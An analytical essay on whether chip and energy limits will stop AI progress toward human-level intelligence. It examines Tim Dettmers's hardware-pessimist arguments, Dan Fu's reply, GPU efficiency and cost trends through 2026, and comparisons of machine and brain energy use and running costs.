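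Developers got most of the remaining growth by using more chips for longer, an approach Dettmers had expected to stop working. He argued that beyond a certain cluster size, communication between chips cancels the benefit of adding more, and said that doubling the number of GPUs sometimes doubled the training time. But by Epoch AI's count, the largest AI data centre had computing power equivalent to 80,000 H100s in August 2024, and by November 2026 the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.5 million. A company need not use a whole site for one training run, so there may still be a maximum useful cluster size, but the growth in training runs shows that it must be well above the size of the clusters of 2020.

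Dettmers also misjudged two technologies. He thought stacking memory chips was too unreliable to make much economic sense and that this was unlikely to change, but stacked memory is now standard on AI GPUs. He also expected the field to switch to wafer-sized processors within a few years, but NVIDIA's chips still supply over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and Google's and Amazon's supply much of the rest.

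### The 2025 essay

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers starts from the fact that a chip must bring distant pieces of information together and combine them to compute anything useful. Smaller transistors make the combining much more efficient, but they help less with the fetching. He says the resources needed for fetching grow with the square of the distance. (This is true of the delay in a plain wire, but designers put amplifiers along long wires, which makes the delay roughly proportional to the distance.) As a result, memory takes up most of the area of a modern chip. Dettmers thinks engineers could easily build a chip that did 10^19 operations a second, nearly 300 times Rubin's 4-bit rate, but that no memory could supply it with data.

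He believes the transformer is also close to a physical optimum, because its layers alternate between combining information that is already in one place and collecting information from elsewhere in the text, and do both in about the simplest way possible. He gives no calculation to support this, although his conclusion depends heavily on it. If a better model architecture could do the same work with a tenth of the data movement, AI could improve without better chips.

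Dettmers then proposes a general rule that linear progress needs exponential resources, so each further step of the same size takes several times the resources of the one before. One reason he gives is that physical resources take up space and interfere with each other as they accumulate. The other is that ideas in the same field mostly refine one another, so each new one adds less. His example is particle physics, where experiments costing billions of dollars have ruled out theories without explaining dark matter.

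The rule applies to progress within one line of work. Dettmers accepts that researchers can escape diminishing returns by moving to a more independent problem, but says that each new problem soon has diminishing returns too. How far AI can still go then depends on how many independent problems are left, which the rule does not specify.

For GPUs, he thinks there are almost none. He writes that their performance per cost "maxed out" around 2018 and that designers have since added a series of features that each worked only once:

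- 16-bit numbers, which are half as long as the 32-bit numbers that most programs used before.
- Tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time.
- High-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips next to the processor.
- Circuits that move blocks of data without occupying the rest of the chip.
- 8-bit numbers, and then 4-bit numbers.

Dettmers, who has studied number formats, says any further change to them would save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse. He still expects high-bandwidth memory to get better and manufacturers to find cheaper ways to assemble large processors from several smaller pieces. He says engineers can also improve how the chips in a rack work together, but he expects these gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

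This matters because AI models have improved mainly by using more computation. Dettmers argues that steady progress requires exponentially more computation, but that its cost stayed steady while GPUs also improved exponentially. Without better GPUs, he argues, the cost grows exponentially. He concluded in December 2025 that scaling had one or perhaps two years left before further growth became physically infeasible.

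Even if all of this were right, it would not show that AGI will never happen. That also depends on how much more computation human-level intelligence needs, and the 2025 essay gives no figure. If the requirement were ten times what the models of 2025 used, two more years of growth would be more than enough.

### Robots and markets

Some of Dettmers's other arguments have little to do with chips. He says robot learning follows scaling laws much like those of language models, so the cost of collecting data in the physical world holds robots back. He also sees little demand for more capable robots. Factories already use specialized machines, and he would rather spend two minutes unloading his dishwasher than buy a robot to do it. Nobody has automated stitching sleeves onto T-shirts, but he doesn't think that would be worth much either. But a lack of demand would not limit what machines can do,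 since a robot that could sew any garment would still have that skill if nobody bought it.

Dettmers also warns that AI hardware could quickly lose value. Better software, efficient programs for running openly available models, or a switch to other chips could let small companies match the largest ones. That would hurt investors, but it would mean that human-level AI needs less hardware than they had assumed. So far the problem has been scarcity. In 2026 Epoch AI warned that a shortage of computing power was probably near, especially for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks and must keep track of a lot of text.

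Dettmers finds AI useful for some of his own work. In *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?*, Dettmers (2026) reports that agents let him do several pieces of software engineering in parallel, but when he built an agent-based email system and timed himself, ordinary Gmail was faster. He thinks AI's importance will depend on how widely people use it and how much it helps them. According to the outline of PodRocket's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, Dan Fu, his best-known critic on hardware, came to a similar view in a debate between them. They disagree mainly about how much more the hardware can do.

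### Fu's reply

Fu leads research on kernels at Together AI, a company that runs AI models for customers. A kernel is a small program that controls how a GPU carries out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Fu published a reply, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, within a week of Dettmers's essay. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he accepts that the constraints are real but argues that AI is nowhere near them, because it uses so little of the existing hardware.

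Fu measures this by utilization, which is the arithmetic a model requires divided by the arithmetic the chips could do in the same time at their rated speed. He says leading training runs often achieve only about 20 percent, and inference often less than 10 percent.

Raising utilization from 20 to 40 percent would double the useful work from each chip. A developer could train the same model in half the time, or train with twice as much computation for the same money. But utilization can't exceed 100 percent, so a training run that starts at 20 percent could gain at most a factor of five. The real maximum is lower, because chips have to wait for data from memory and from each other, and some break down during a long run.

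A factor of five is small compared with recent growth in computation for leading training runs, which has doubled about every five months. Reaching 40 percent utilization would equal about five months of that growth, and perfect utilization would equal a year. The same gains are larger relative to improvements in the chips themselves. Performance per dollar has recently risen 49 percent a year, and at that rate chips take 1.7 years to improve twofold and four years to improve fivefold.

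Inference seems to have more room for improvement. A chip at 5 percent utilization could in principle do twenty times as much, but much of its arithmetic capacity is idle because memory can't supply data fast enough. Dettmers regards this idle capacity as useless, so he and Fu draw opposite conclusions from it.

Software can use some of the idle arithmetic units. A company can serve more users at once, and it can have the model guess several tokens ahead and check the guesses together. Both methods produce more text from each fetch of the weights. But serving more users together makes each of them wait longer, and guessing ahead saves time only when enough of the guesses are right.

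Fu also recommends training with 4-bit numbers. This makes utilization harder to interpret, because a chip's rated speed is higher for shorter numbers. A training run that switched from 8 to 4 bits could finish sooner even if its utilization fell.

Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research company SemiAnalysis, makes a bolder version of this argument. Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* summarizes his claim that designing the model, the kernels and the chip together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That would take between six and seven doublings, and several would have to come from something other than utilization, such as models that need less arithmetic. Patel notes that DeepSeek designed parts of its model to suit NVIDIA's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and that the model is hard to run on Google's TPUs. So some of these gains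 may disappear when a company changes its hardware.

Fu's other main point is that the models of 2025 were a lagging indicator, because developers had trained them on older chips. Sales figures support him. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the B300, a chip from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, brought in most of the company's AI revenue, while the H100's share had fallen below 10 percent. Buyers had only just received much of the hardware that Dettmers considered the last significant generation.

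The models released afterwards were better, as Fu expected. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of general capability, and in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that the score was above the existing trend. The share of the improvement that came from newer chips is less clear, because training methods improved too.

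### Performance per watt and per dollar

Dettmers's claim about 2018 is easiest to test by comparing chips at the same precision, so that gains from using shorter number formats do not count as progress. These are NVIDIA's ratings for 16-bit arithmetic, except for Rubin's power figure of 2,300 watts, which comes from the unofficial report.

| Chip | Year | Operations per second (trillions) | Power (watts) | Operations per joule (trillions) | Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) |
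|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 300 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 700 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 8 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 2,300 | 1.7 | 19.2 |

Chips kept improving after 2018. Blackwell did more than five times as much 16-bit arithmetic per joule as the V100. Adding 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory cannot explain this gain, because the V100 already had all three. Half of Dettmers's list therefore predates the supposed peak.

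Since Blackwell, however, the 16-bit figures look much as Dettmers would expect. Rubin is faster mainly because it uses more power. Even at NVIDIA's original rating of 1,800 watts, it would do 2.2 trillion operations per joule, slightly fewer than Blackwell.

NVIDIA concentrated instead on 4-bit arithmetic, where Rubin does about 15 trillion operations per joule compared with Blackwell's 9 trillion. Dettmers cannot attribute this gain to the introduction of 4-bit numbers, because Blackwell already had them. A gain of about 70 percent in two years is still meaningful, though much of it may come from giving a larger share of the chip to one kind of arithmetic, which designers cannot do indefinitely.

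Data centres have improved at a similar rate. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, so each watt supplied about a third more computation every year.

Dettmers wrote about performance per cost, and the evidence on that measure contradicts him more clearly. Epoch AI estimates that between 2019 and 2025, the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their cost doubled every thirteen. Performance per dollar therefore rose by about a third a year, or more than fivefold in six years. For chips alone, Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation.

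Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Someone who looked only at the data before the switch could reasonably have concluded that it had stopped improving. Rubin chips had barely reached the market by late 2026, so it is too early to say whether they will produce another jump.

Google's TPUs, which it designs with Broadcom, are also getting faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled. The average chip was therefore about 20 percent more powerful. The increase reflects a shift in sales toward newer models, and without prices it doesn't show whether buyers got more computing power for their money.

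Dettmers could reply that all these figures include gains from features that worked only once. But engineers have always improved chips through separate inventions, and each one looks like a one-off afterwards. To show that progress is over, he would have to establish that no more inventions are coming, and people have wrongly predicted this since at least the 1970s, as Moravec pointed out. Developers are also still learning to train with 4-bit numbers, the latest item on Dettmers's list, so chips have not yet delivered the full benefit of that format. According to Epoch AI, new number formats have taken three or four years to come into wide use.

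### Racks and memory

NVIDIA's NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs so closely that they can share one large model. Dettmers says that a central problem in running such a system is moving the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that a model can continue a conversation without reprocessing it from the start. SemiAnalysis agrees that serving agents is a system-wide problem. Each step of an agent's work adds to the same long history, so the system must either send the next request to the chips that already hold the cache or move the cache quickly to other chips.

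Better systems can raise performance by far more than the increase in the chips' ratings. NVIDIA (2026) compared its Rubin and Blackwell racks on MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark of AI agents. Both ran Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, and had to give each user at least 50 tokens a second.

| | Blackwell (GB300) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 48 | 32 |
| Requests served at once | 48 | 1,024 |
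| Tokens per second | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 60 | 101 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 46 | 1,294 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 37 | 410 |

Rubin generated 28 times as much text per GPU as Blackwell and 11 times as much per kilowatt, although its rated 4-bit speed and memory bandwidth are only a little over twice Blackwell's. Much of the difference comes from the requirement that each user receive 50 tokens a second. To meet it, the Blackwell system could serve only one request per GPU, so it fetched the model's weights for very few users at a time. Rubin could serve 32 requests per GPU at that speed and share each fetch among many more users. With a lower speed requirement, Blackwell could also have served more users at once, which would probably have narrowed the gap.

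NVIDIA had reported an even larger gain in August. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, writes that Rubin racks did up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell racks on recorded coding sessions, and that Blackwell had done up to 15 times as much as Hopper. Each figure describes the most favorable conditions for one comparison, so the two cannot be multiplied to give a 450-fold gain over two generations. The methods include using separate GPUs to read a request and to write the answer, and combining many small operations into one so that the GPUs wait less.

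Dettmers allowed for gains from racks until 2026 or 2027, so these results do not contradict him, but they show that such gains were still large at the end of 2026. His deadline will be easier to judge when NVIDIA releases the generation after Rubin. If that generation's racks improve only as much as the ratings of its chips, he will have been about right.

Total capacity shows the same difference between a chip's arithmetic and what it can do for users. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. In *AI inference capacity grew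 4.6× in one year*, Li attributes this largely to newer chips and expects the pace to slow.

This counts against the view that memory must keep falling further behind. The V100 could fetch about 7 bytes for every thousand 16-bit operations. The H100 could fetch about 3.4, as Dettmers would have predicted, but Rubin can fetch 4.8. The balance has still worsened at the lowest precision each chip supports. To stay busy, the V100 had to use each 16-bit number about 280 times, while Rubin has to use each 4-bit number about 900 times.

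Dettmers's argument about cost is better supported. NVIDIA (2026) calls high-bandwidth memory the "most expensive, and most contested" memory in a data centre. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, treat it as the bottleneck in producing AI hardware and use its supply to estimate how many GPUs companies can make. They calculate that, even with this constraint, the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the most capable current models.

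### Is scaling about to end?

Dettmers's rule about exponential resources fits the recent record well. The computation used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year, and the cost 3.5-fold. Over the same period, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen roughly linearly, by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. At those rates, each point costs about 9 percent more than the one before.

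But new ideas can change how much each point costs. Models without reasoning, which do not work through a problem at length before answering, improved by only 6 points a year. If training costs were rising equally fast for them, each point cost 23 percent more than the last. The index has no mark for human level, so nobody can use it to calculate the cost of reaching that level.

Better chips have contributed less to the growth in computation than Dettmers's account suggests. Computation has grown fivefold for every 3.5-fold rise in costs. Measured in orders of magnitude, better chips have covered only about a fifth of that growth, and developers have paid for the rest by spending more. Dettmers is right that this cannot continue forever. But large language models have depended on rapidly growing budgets since 2020, so a slowdown in chips would change their economics less suddenly than he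 implies. Other savings also matter. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the price of getting a given benchmark score has fallen six times faster than the price of computation.

The first year of Dettmers's "one, maybe two more years" ended in December 2026 with no sign of a plateau. Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the forecast based on earlier models, and the size of the largest data centre was doubling every seven months. His one-year prediction has therefore failed, while the two-year prediction remains open until the end of 2027.

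There is some evidence that growth will slow. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since, but Epoch AI notes that this slowdown is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between generations of chips. NVIDIA had not recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation, by the end of July 2026. The largest planned site that Epoch AI lists, Meta's Hyperion, should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. That is about 2.5 times the current record, but doubling every seven months would require a fourfold increase.

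Training runs also cannot keep growing faster than the world's supply of chips. Total AI computing capacity has risen about 3.3-fold a year, so if the largest runs grow fivefold a year, their share of that capacity must rise by about half annually. If the largest run used a fiftieth of the world's capacity today, the largest run in nine or ten years would need all of it. This is the kind of limit Dettmers describes, but it would arrive well after 2027. Epoch AI expects the current trends to continue until 2030.

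Developers may not need another decade of growth to get the computing power that Dettmers once considered out of reach. In 2015 he estimated that the brain does 10^21 FLOP/s. At their rated speeds, 1.5 million H100s would do about 1.5 × 10^21 on 16-bit numbers, so Colossus 2's rated speed already exceeds his estimate. At Fu's 20 percent utilization, it would do about 3 × 10^20, or about a third of the estimate. It would use nearly a gigawatt, as much power as almost 50 million brains.

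## Does it matter that machines use more power than brains?

Some skeptics note that Colossus 2 uses far more power than a brain, which runs on 20 watts, and take this as a sign that current chips are the wrong kind of machine. They reason that if chips need thousands or millions of times more power for the same work, engineers seem to have missed whatever makes brains efficient.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) starts from the contrast between the power that machines and brains use. This contrast shows that much more efficient designs are possible, since the brain is one. Hardware skeptics want to draw the stronger conclusion that machines made of current chips will never reach human-level intelligence or will never be worth running. To support that, they have to show that nobody could supply the power or that nobody would pay for it.

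### The power needed to copy a brain

The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued in 2015 that nobody could supply the power a human-level machine would need. He wrote that a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts (10 trillion watts), over half of what humanity uses, while a brain uses about 10 watts. Closing the gap would take 40 doublings of efficiency, or about 120 years at three years per doubling. Krauss thought this extremely unlikely unless computers changed in some essential way.

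In *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg (2016) worked backward from a figure of 10 terawatts. The average computer then used about 25 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per operation, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations a second, more than most estimates of what a brain does. A good graphics card of the time used only 0.04 nanojoules per operation, which would have cut the power needed to 16 gigawatts. At its rated 16-bit speed, NVIDIA's Rubin would need about 240 megawatts for the same work, a quarter of what Colossus 2 uses.

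Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, make the most elaborate version of the argument. They put a real brain's power use at 12 watts and compare it with that of a detailed simulation of brain tissue, rather than counting operations.

The simulation came from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which models mouse brains in molecular detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours, so it ran about 30,000 times slower than life. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, which raises the power to 2.7 gigawatts. Running in real time would multiply this by another 30,000. Stiefel and Coggan conclude that the brain is 2.7 × 10^13 times as efficient as silicon, and they use this factor in a formula:

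power of a superintelligence = power of one brain × efficiency gap × number of people it must match × margin of superiority.

These estimates use a margin of 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. A machine that had to surpass all 8 billion people together would need 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2 percent of the Sun's total output. One that had to surpass a single person would need 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

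These totals are about four times too high, because 2.7 gigawatts is 2.25 × 10^8 times 12 watts and Stiefel and Coggan use 9 × 10^8. Even after correction, one superior mind would still need 200 times American capacity. Their choice of simulation matters far more. Simulating a whole brain that way in real time would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP/s, which is 400 million times Carlsmith's best guess and 400 times even Dettmers's estimate.

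Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not reproduce the brain's biology, but say it must do the same amount of computation. They accept that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of 1,000. The deep network that imitated a single neuron saved more, running about 2,000 times as fast as the simulation it replaced. They also rule out cleverer programs by definition, saying such programs would not be truly intelligent.

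Even after the correction, their method assigns about 800 watts to each neuron. At that rate, the whole of Colossus 2 could match only about 1.2 million neurons, roughly as many as a honeybee has. Sandberg made a similar objection to Krauss. By Krauss's figure, a 2015 graphics card was equivalent to about a hundred-billionth of a brain, yet such cards could already transcribe speech fairly well.

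### The same task at a different level

Sandberg's main objection is that a machine and a person may do the same task in entirely different ways. For example, a person takes about an hour to add up a list of a thousand numbers, and the brain uses 72,000 joules in that time. A machine that uses 25 nanojoules per operation needs 25 millionths of a joule for a thousand additions, about a three-billionth as much. The person's neurons do a huge amount of work during the hour, but very little of it is needed for the sum.

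The brain's 20-watt power use shows only that a system that efficient can exist. Other systems might do the same mental tasks with far less energy or far more. Sandberg lists possible savings, including simpler models of neurons, which can cut the arithmetic a hundredfold, and specialized chips, which can save another factor of 10 to 100. Computers can also do some operations on large tables of numbers directly, while a brain would have to approximate them through local changes at each synapse.

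Sandberg also estimates the minimum power needed. In one simple model, a network of neurons loses about one bit of information per spike. At 10^11 spikes a second, losing that information would take less than a billionth of a watt at the Landauer limit. He calls this a very weak bound, and it is more than twenty orders of magnitude below Stiefel and Coggan's figure. Knowing that a brain uses 20 watts does not tell us where in that range a machine would fall.

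People built computers to add numbers. Stiefel and Coggan prefer the example of building a footpath, which requires planning a space and using several tools on different materials. In 2023 they thought this took more computation than any advanced AI system could perform. The brain may well be close to the best possible method for such work, as Christiano suspected it was for some tasks. Showing this for even one important ability would make the energy argument much stronger, but neither Krauss nor Stiefel and Coggan do so.

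### What 200 kilowatts would cost

Another reply is that machines do waste energy, but this doesn't matter as long as the electricity is affordable. Ten thousand times a brain's power is 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than many people earn.

But this leaves out the cost of the chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. A 200-kilowatt share therefore costs $7.6 million up front. Spread over five years of continuous use, that comes to $173 an hour, and the running costs add about $21. The true figure is somewhat lower, because buildings last longer than five years. At nearly $200 an hour, the machine would be too expensive for most jobs.

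By the same figures, a data centre costs a little under $1 an hour per kilowatt. For $25 an hour, a machine could use about 26 kilowatts, or 1,300 times as much as a brain. So power matters mostly as a measure of how much hardware the machine needs. The following estimates apply these prices to Rubin GPUs running at their rated 16-bit speed.

| Computation the machine needs (FLOP/s) | Power | Electricity per hour | Total cost per hour |
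|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 0.6 kilowatts | $0.06 | $0.56 |
| 10^17 | 58 kilowatts | $6 | $56 |
| 10^19 | 5.8 megawatts | $580 | $5,600 |
| 10^21 | 580 megawatts | $58,000 | $560,000 |

If the chips reached only 20 percent of their rated speed, every cost would be five times as high, and a machine that needed 10^16 FLOP/s would cost about $28 an hour. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, so existing chips may already be able to run human-level intelligence cheaply, if someone finds the right program. Memory could raise the cost unless many copies of the same mind shared the hardware, since holding even the lower estimate of the brain's memory would take 350 Rubin GPUs, at about $780 an hour.

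Even if the hourly cost of running each machine were tolerable, there might not be enough power for all of them. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the capacity of the Colossus 2 data center at 946 megawatts, which could power 47 million brains at 20 watts each but only about 4,700 machines at 200 kilowatts each. That many machines working as scientists without rest could do a great deal of research, but they could not replace a country's workforce. A hundred million of them would use 20 terawatts, about 17 times the generating capacity of the United States.

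The AI agents of 2026 use far less than 200 kilowatts each. In NVIDIA's test, its Rubin racks used about 99 watts per agent request, five times a brain's power and about as much as a whole human body uses. Colossus 2 could power more than nine million agents at that rate. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that chips shipped through 2027 could run at least 33 million agents. At 200 kilowatts each, even 33 million would need 6.6 terawatts.

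These agents cannot do everything a competent human can, so 99 watts is not a measure of the power human-level intelligence would need. A skeptic can still argue that the missing abilities would take thousands of times more computation than the ones machines already have.

### The $25 condition

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) makes the strongest argument based on cost. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had studied possible successors to the transistor for his doctorate. Both think AGI is possible, and even likely, but they doubt that by 2043 it will do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below the cost of human labor.

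"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" lists ten things that must go right, from inventing the programs to avoiding wars, and multiplies their probabilities to get 0.4 percent. The least likely, at 16 percent, is that running an AI equivalent to one human worker will cost less than $25 an hour.

One estimate of the present cost starts with 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. It adds three orders of magnitude because real neurons are more complex than artificial ones, and two more because a neuron computes whether to fire about a hundred times a second, not just when it does fire. The result is 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. An H100 did about 10^15 useful operations a second and would rent for perhaps $2.50 an hour at large scale, so a machine that matched the brain would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. At the upper figure, it would need a million H100s, whose electricity alone would cost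 about $100,000 an hour. The total has to fall by at least five orders of magnitude.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect chips to contribute only one or two of these. The performance per dollar of NVIDIA's chips had been improving by about 27 percent a year, which would give a 38-fold gain in fifteen years. At Epoch AI's more recent figure of 49 percent, the gain would be about 400-fold, still far short of 100,000. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a new computing technology taking over in time at less than 1 percent. Of the six past transistor improvements they examined, the fastest took about 12 years to go from prototype to mass production.

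Even with cheap electricity, heat would limit how many machines could run. If each used a gigawatt, 100 million of them would give off about as much heat as the Earth receives from the Sun.

The other three or four orders of magnitude would therefore have to come from programs that need much less computation than a brain performs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are more than 99 percent sure that, if AGI becomes as cheap as human labor by 2043, this will be the reason. Although they spend many pages on semiconductors, their view is thus close to Sandberg's, in that the outcome depends on how much computation intelligence requires.

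They admit nobody knows this amount. They divide the possibilities into ten bands, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less up to 10^25 or more, and give each a 10 percent chance. The lowest band contributes about 10 of the 16 percentage points. Someone who gave that band a 50 percent chance, which Carlsmith's judgment would support, would get a probability of at least 49 percent with the same forecast for chips. In their defense, Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough for a good program, and the first programs to reach human level may be very wasteful.

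### One task, done by a machine and by a person

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* warns that efficiency comparisons are meaningful only if they specify what they include.

GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at doctoral level. Roodman and Bye estimate that in January 2025 a version of OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, $0.0004 would buy 4 watt-hours of electricity, enough to run a brain for 12 minutes. If the price covered all the costs, and electricity made up about a tenth of them, as in the calculation above, the model used about 0.4 watt-hours per question, enough to run a brain for a little over a minute.

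Suppose a specialist takes half an hour to answer the same question and earns $25 an hour.

| What the comparison includes | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, or the brain alone | 0.4 to 4 watt-hours | 10 watt-hours |
| The person's whole body, at 100 watts | | 50 watt-hours |
| The body plus an office and computer, at a further 200 watts | | 150 watt-hours |
| Price or salary | $0.0004 | $12.50 |

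A skeptic would count only the brain's energy, while a defender of current chips would add the office and the salary, and could also include the energy used to grow and transport food. The machine uses less energy by any of these methods. But the specialist's body would have used about the same energy if she had spent the half hour watching television, so her answer hardly added to the world's energy use. The model's advantage in price is much larger than its advantage in energy because people are paid for their time.

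Longer tasks take much more energy. In NVIDIA's test, Rubin racks generated 410 tokens a second for each kilowatt, or one token per 2.4 joules. At that rate, a 500-word page would take about half a watt-hour, and 50,000 tokens of reasoning would take 34 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for an hour and 40 minutes. An agent that generated 10 million tokens on a large project would use nearly 7 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a brain for two weeks. If the project would have taken a person two weeks, the agent and the person's brain would use about the same amount of energy. At the rate Blackwell racks achieved in the same test, the agent would use 11 times as much.

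An exam question is also an easy case, because it is short and comes with a list of possible answers. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's summary points out that in real work a buyer also pays for failed attempts, checking, and the person who approves the result. Those costs may fall much more slowly than the price of an answer.

Large totals can make AI look more wasteful than it is. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* says that running ChatGPT 3.5 took about $700,000 of energy a day, and calls this a questionable return. If 10 million people used it in a day, the energy would cost 7 cents per person.

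Many tasks do not need a data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. Such a card uses several hundred watts, perhaps 15 to 30 times as much as a brain.

### Why prices have fallen so fast

The price of answering the GPQA question fell unusually quickly, but Roodman and Bye find large declines on all five benchmarks they examined, which cover mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of achieving a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year on average, with declines of 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

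Better chips account for only part of this decline. If their performance per dollar rises 49 percent a year, they contribute about a sixth of it, measured in orders of magnitude, and other causes must lower the cost almost ninefold a year. Much of the rest comes from smaller models that match older large ones and from software that uses the chips more fully. But some of it reflects competition. The cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reach it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before rivals catch up. A commenter adds that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so today's prices may not reflect the full cost.

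Other studies find somewhat different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of achieving a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and also attributes this to competition, better chips and better programs. In a 2026 CatalystNeuro blog post, *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, Benjamin Dichter finds from measured costs per task that a given level of ability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier.

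Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. Zhu collected 21,024 listed prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality using benchmark scores. The adjusted price fell by about half in a year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens and token use grew faster than the price per token fell. Zhu's index is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out benchmarks that models might have seen in training hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the estimated annual fall from 52 percent to about 21 or 70 percent.

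These results are compatible because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest way to get a fixed score, while Zhu's figure per task reflects the models that companies offer, which keep getting better and thinking for longer. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* likewise describes how reasoning models do better the more a user spends on running them, even as the price of any fixed level of performance falls quickly. A buyer who always wants the best model may therefore save nothing, even though last year's ability now costs much less.

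The rapid decline in costs weakens the view that a mental task requires a fixed amount of computation. If improvements in programs alone cut costs ninefold a year, they would make up the three or four orders of magnitude that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders find missing in about four years. But the cost of reaching a given score starts to fall only after a machine has reached it, so the declines don't show how much the first machine with the remaining human abilities will cost.

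### Training one model and running many copies

The figures so far cover inference but not training. Training one model on all of Colossus 2 for a hundred days would take 2.3 billion kilowatt-hours. A brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in its first thirty years, long enough for a person to grow up and learn a profession, so the training run would use about as much energy as 430,000 brains do in that time.

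Each of those people has to learn separately, but a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that the company could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at once, each producing ten words a second, and that the chips used to train its successor could run even more. Divided among a million copies, the training energy of the imagined run on Colossus 2 would be 2,300 kilowatt-hours per copy, less than half of what one brain uses in thirty years.

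The same applies to money. With the chips included, the hundred days would cost about $2.2 billion, or $2.20 per hour if the model did a billion hours of work. Half a million full-time employees work about a billion hours in a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who expect training to need 10^30 to 10^35 operations, calculate that training would have cost between $700 billion and $70 quadrillion in 2023. But even they think a $700 billion training run could be affordable if its cost were spread over tens of billions of hours.

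A company has to recover the cost of training a model before replacing it, sometimes within months, while workers can use what they learned in school for forty years. The company also pays for experiments and failed runs, and each new model tends to cost more.

Some skills may also be hard to learn from existing data. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give only a 40 percent chance that AGIs will learn faster than humans, because people acquire many skills through years of practice in which each attempt depends on the result of the last. Sandberg is more optimistic, and notes that a network could learn to recognize objects in a week, many months faster than a baby. If a job required years of practice, one copy of an AI could practice for all the others, provided developers could transfer what it had learned.

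## What have programs on today's chips achieved, and what have they not?

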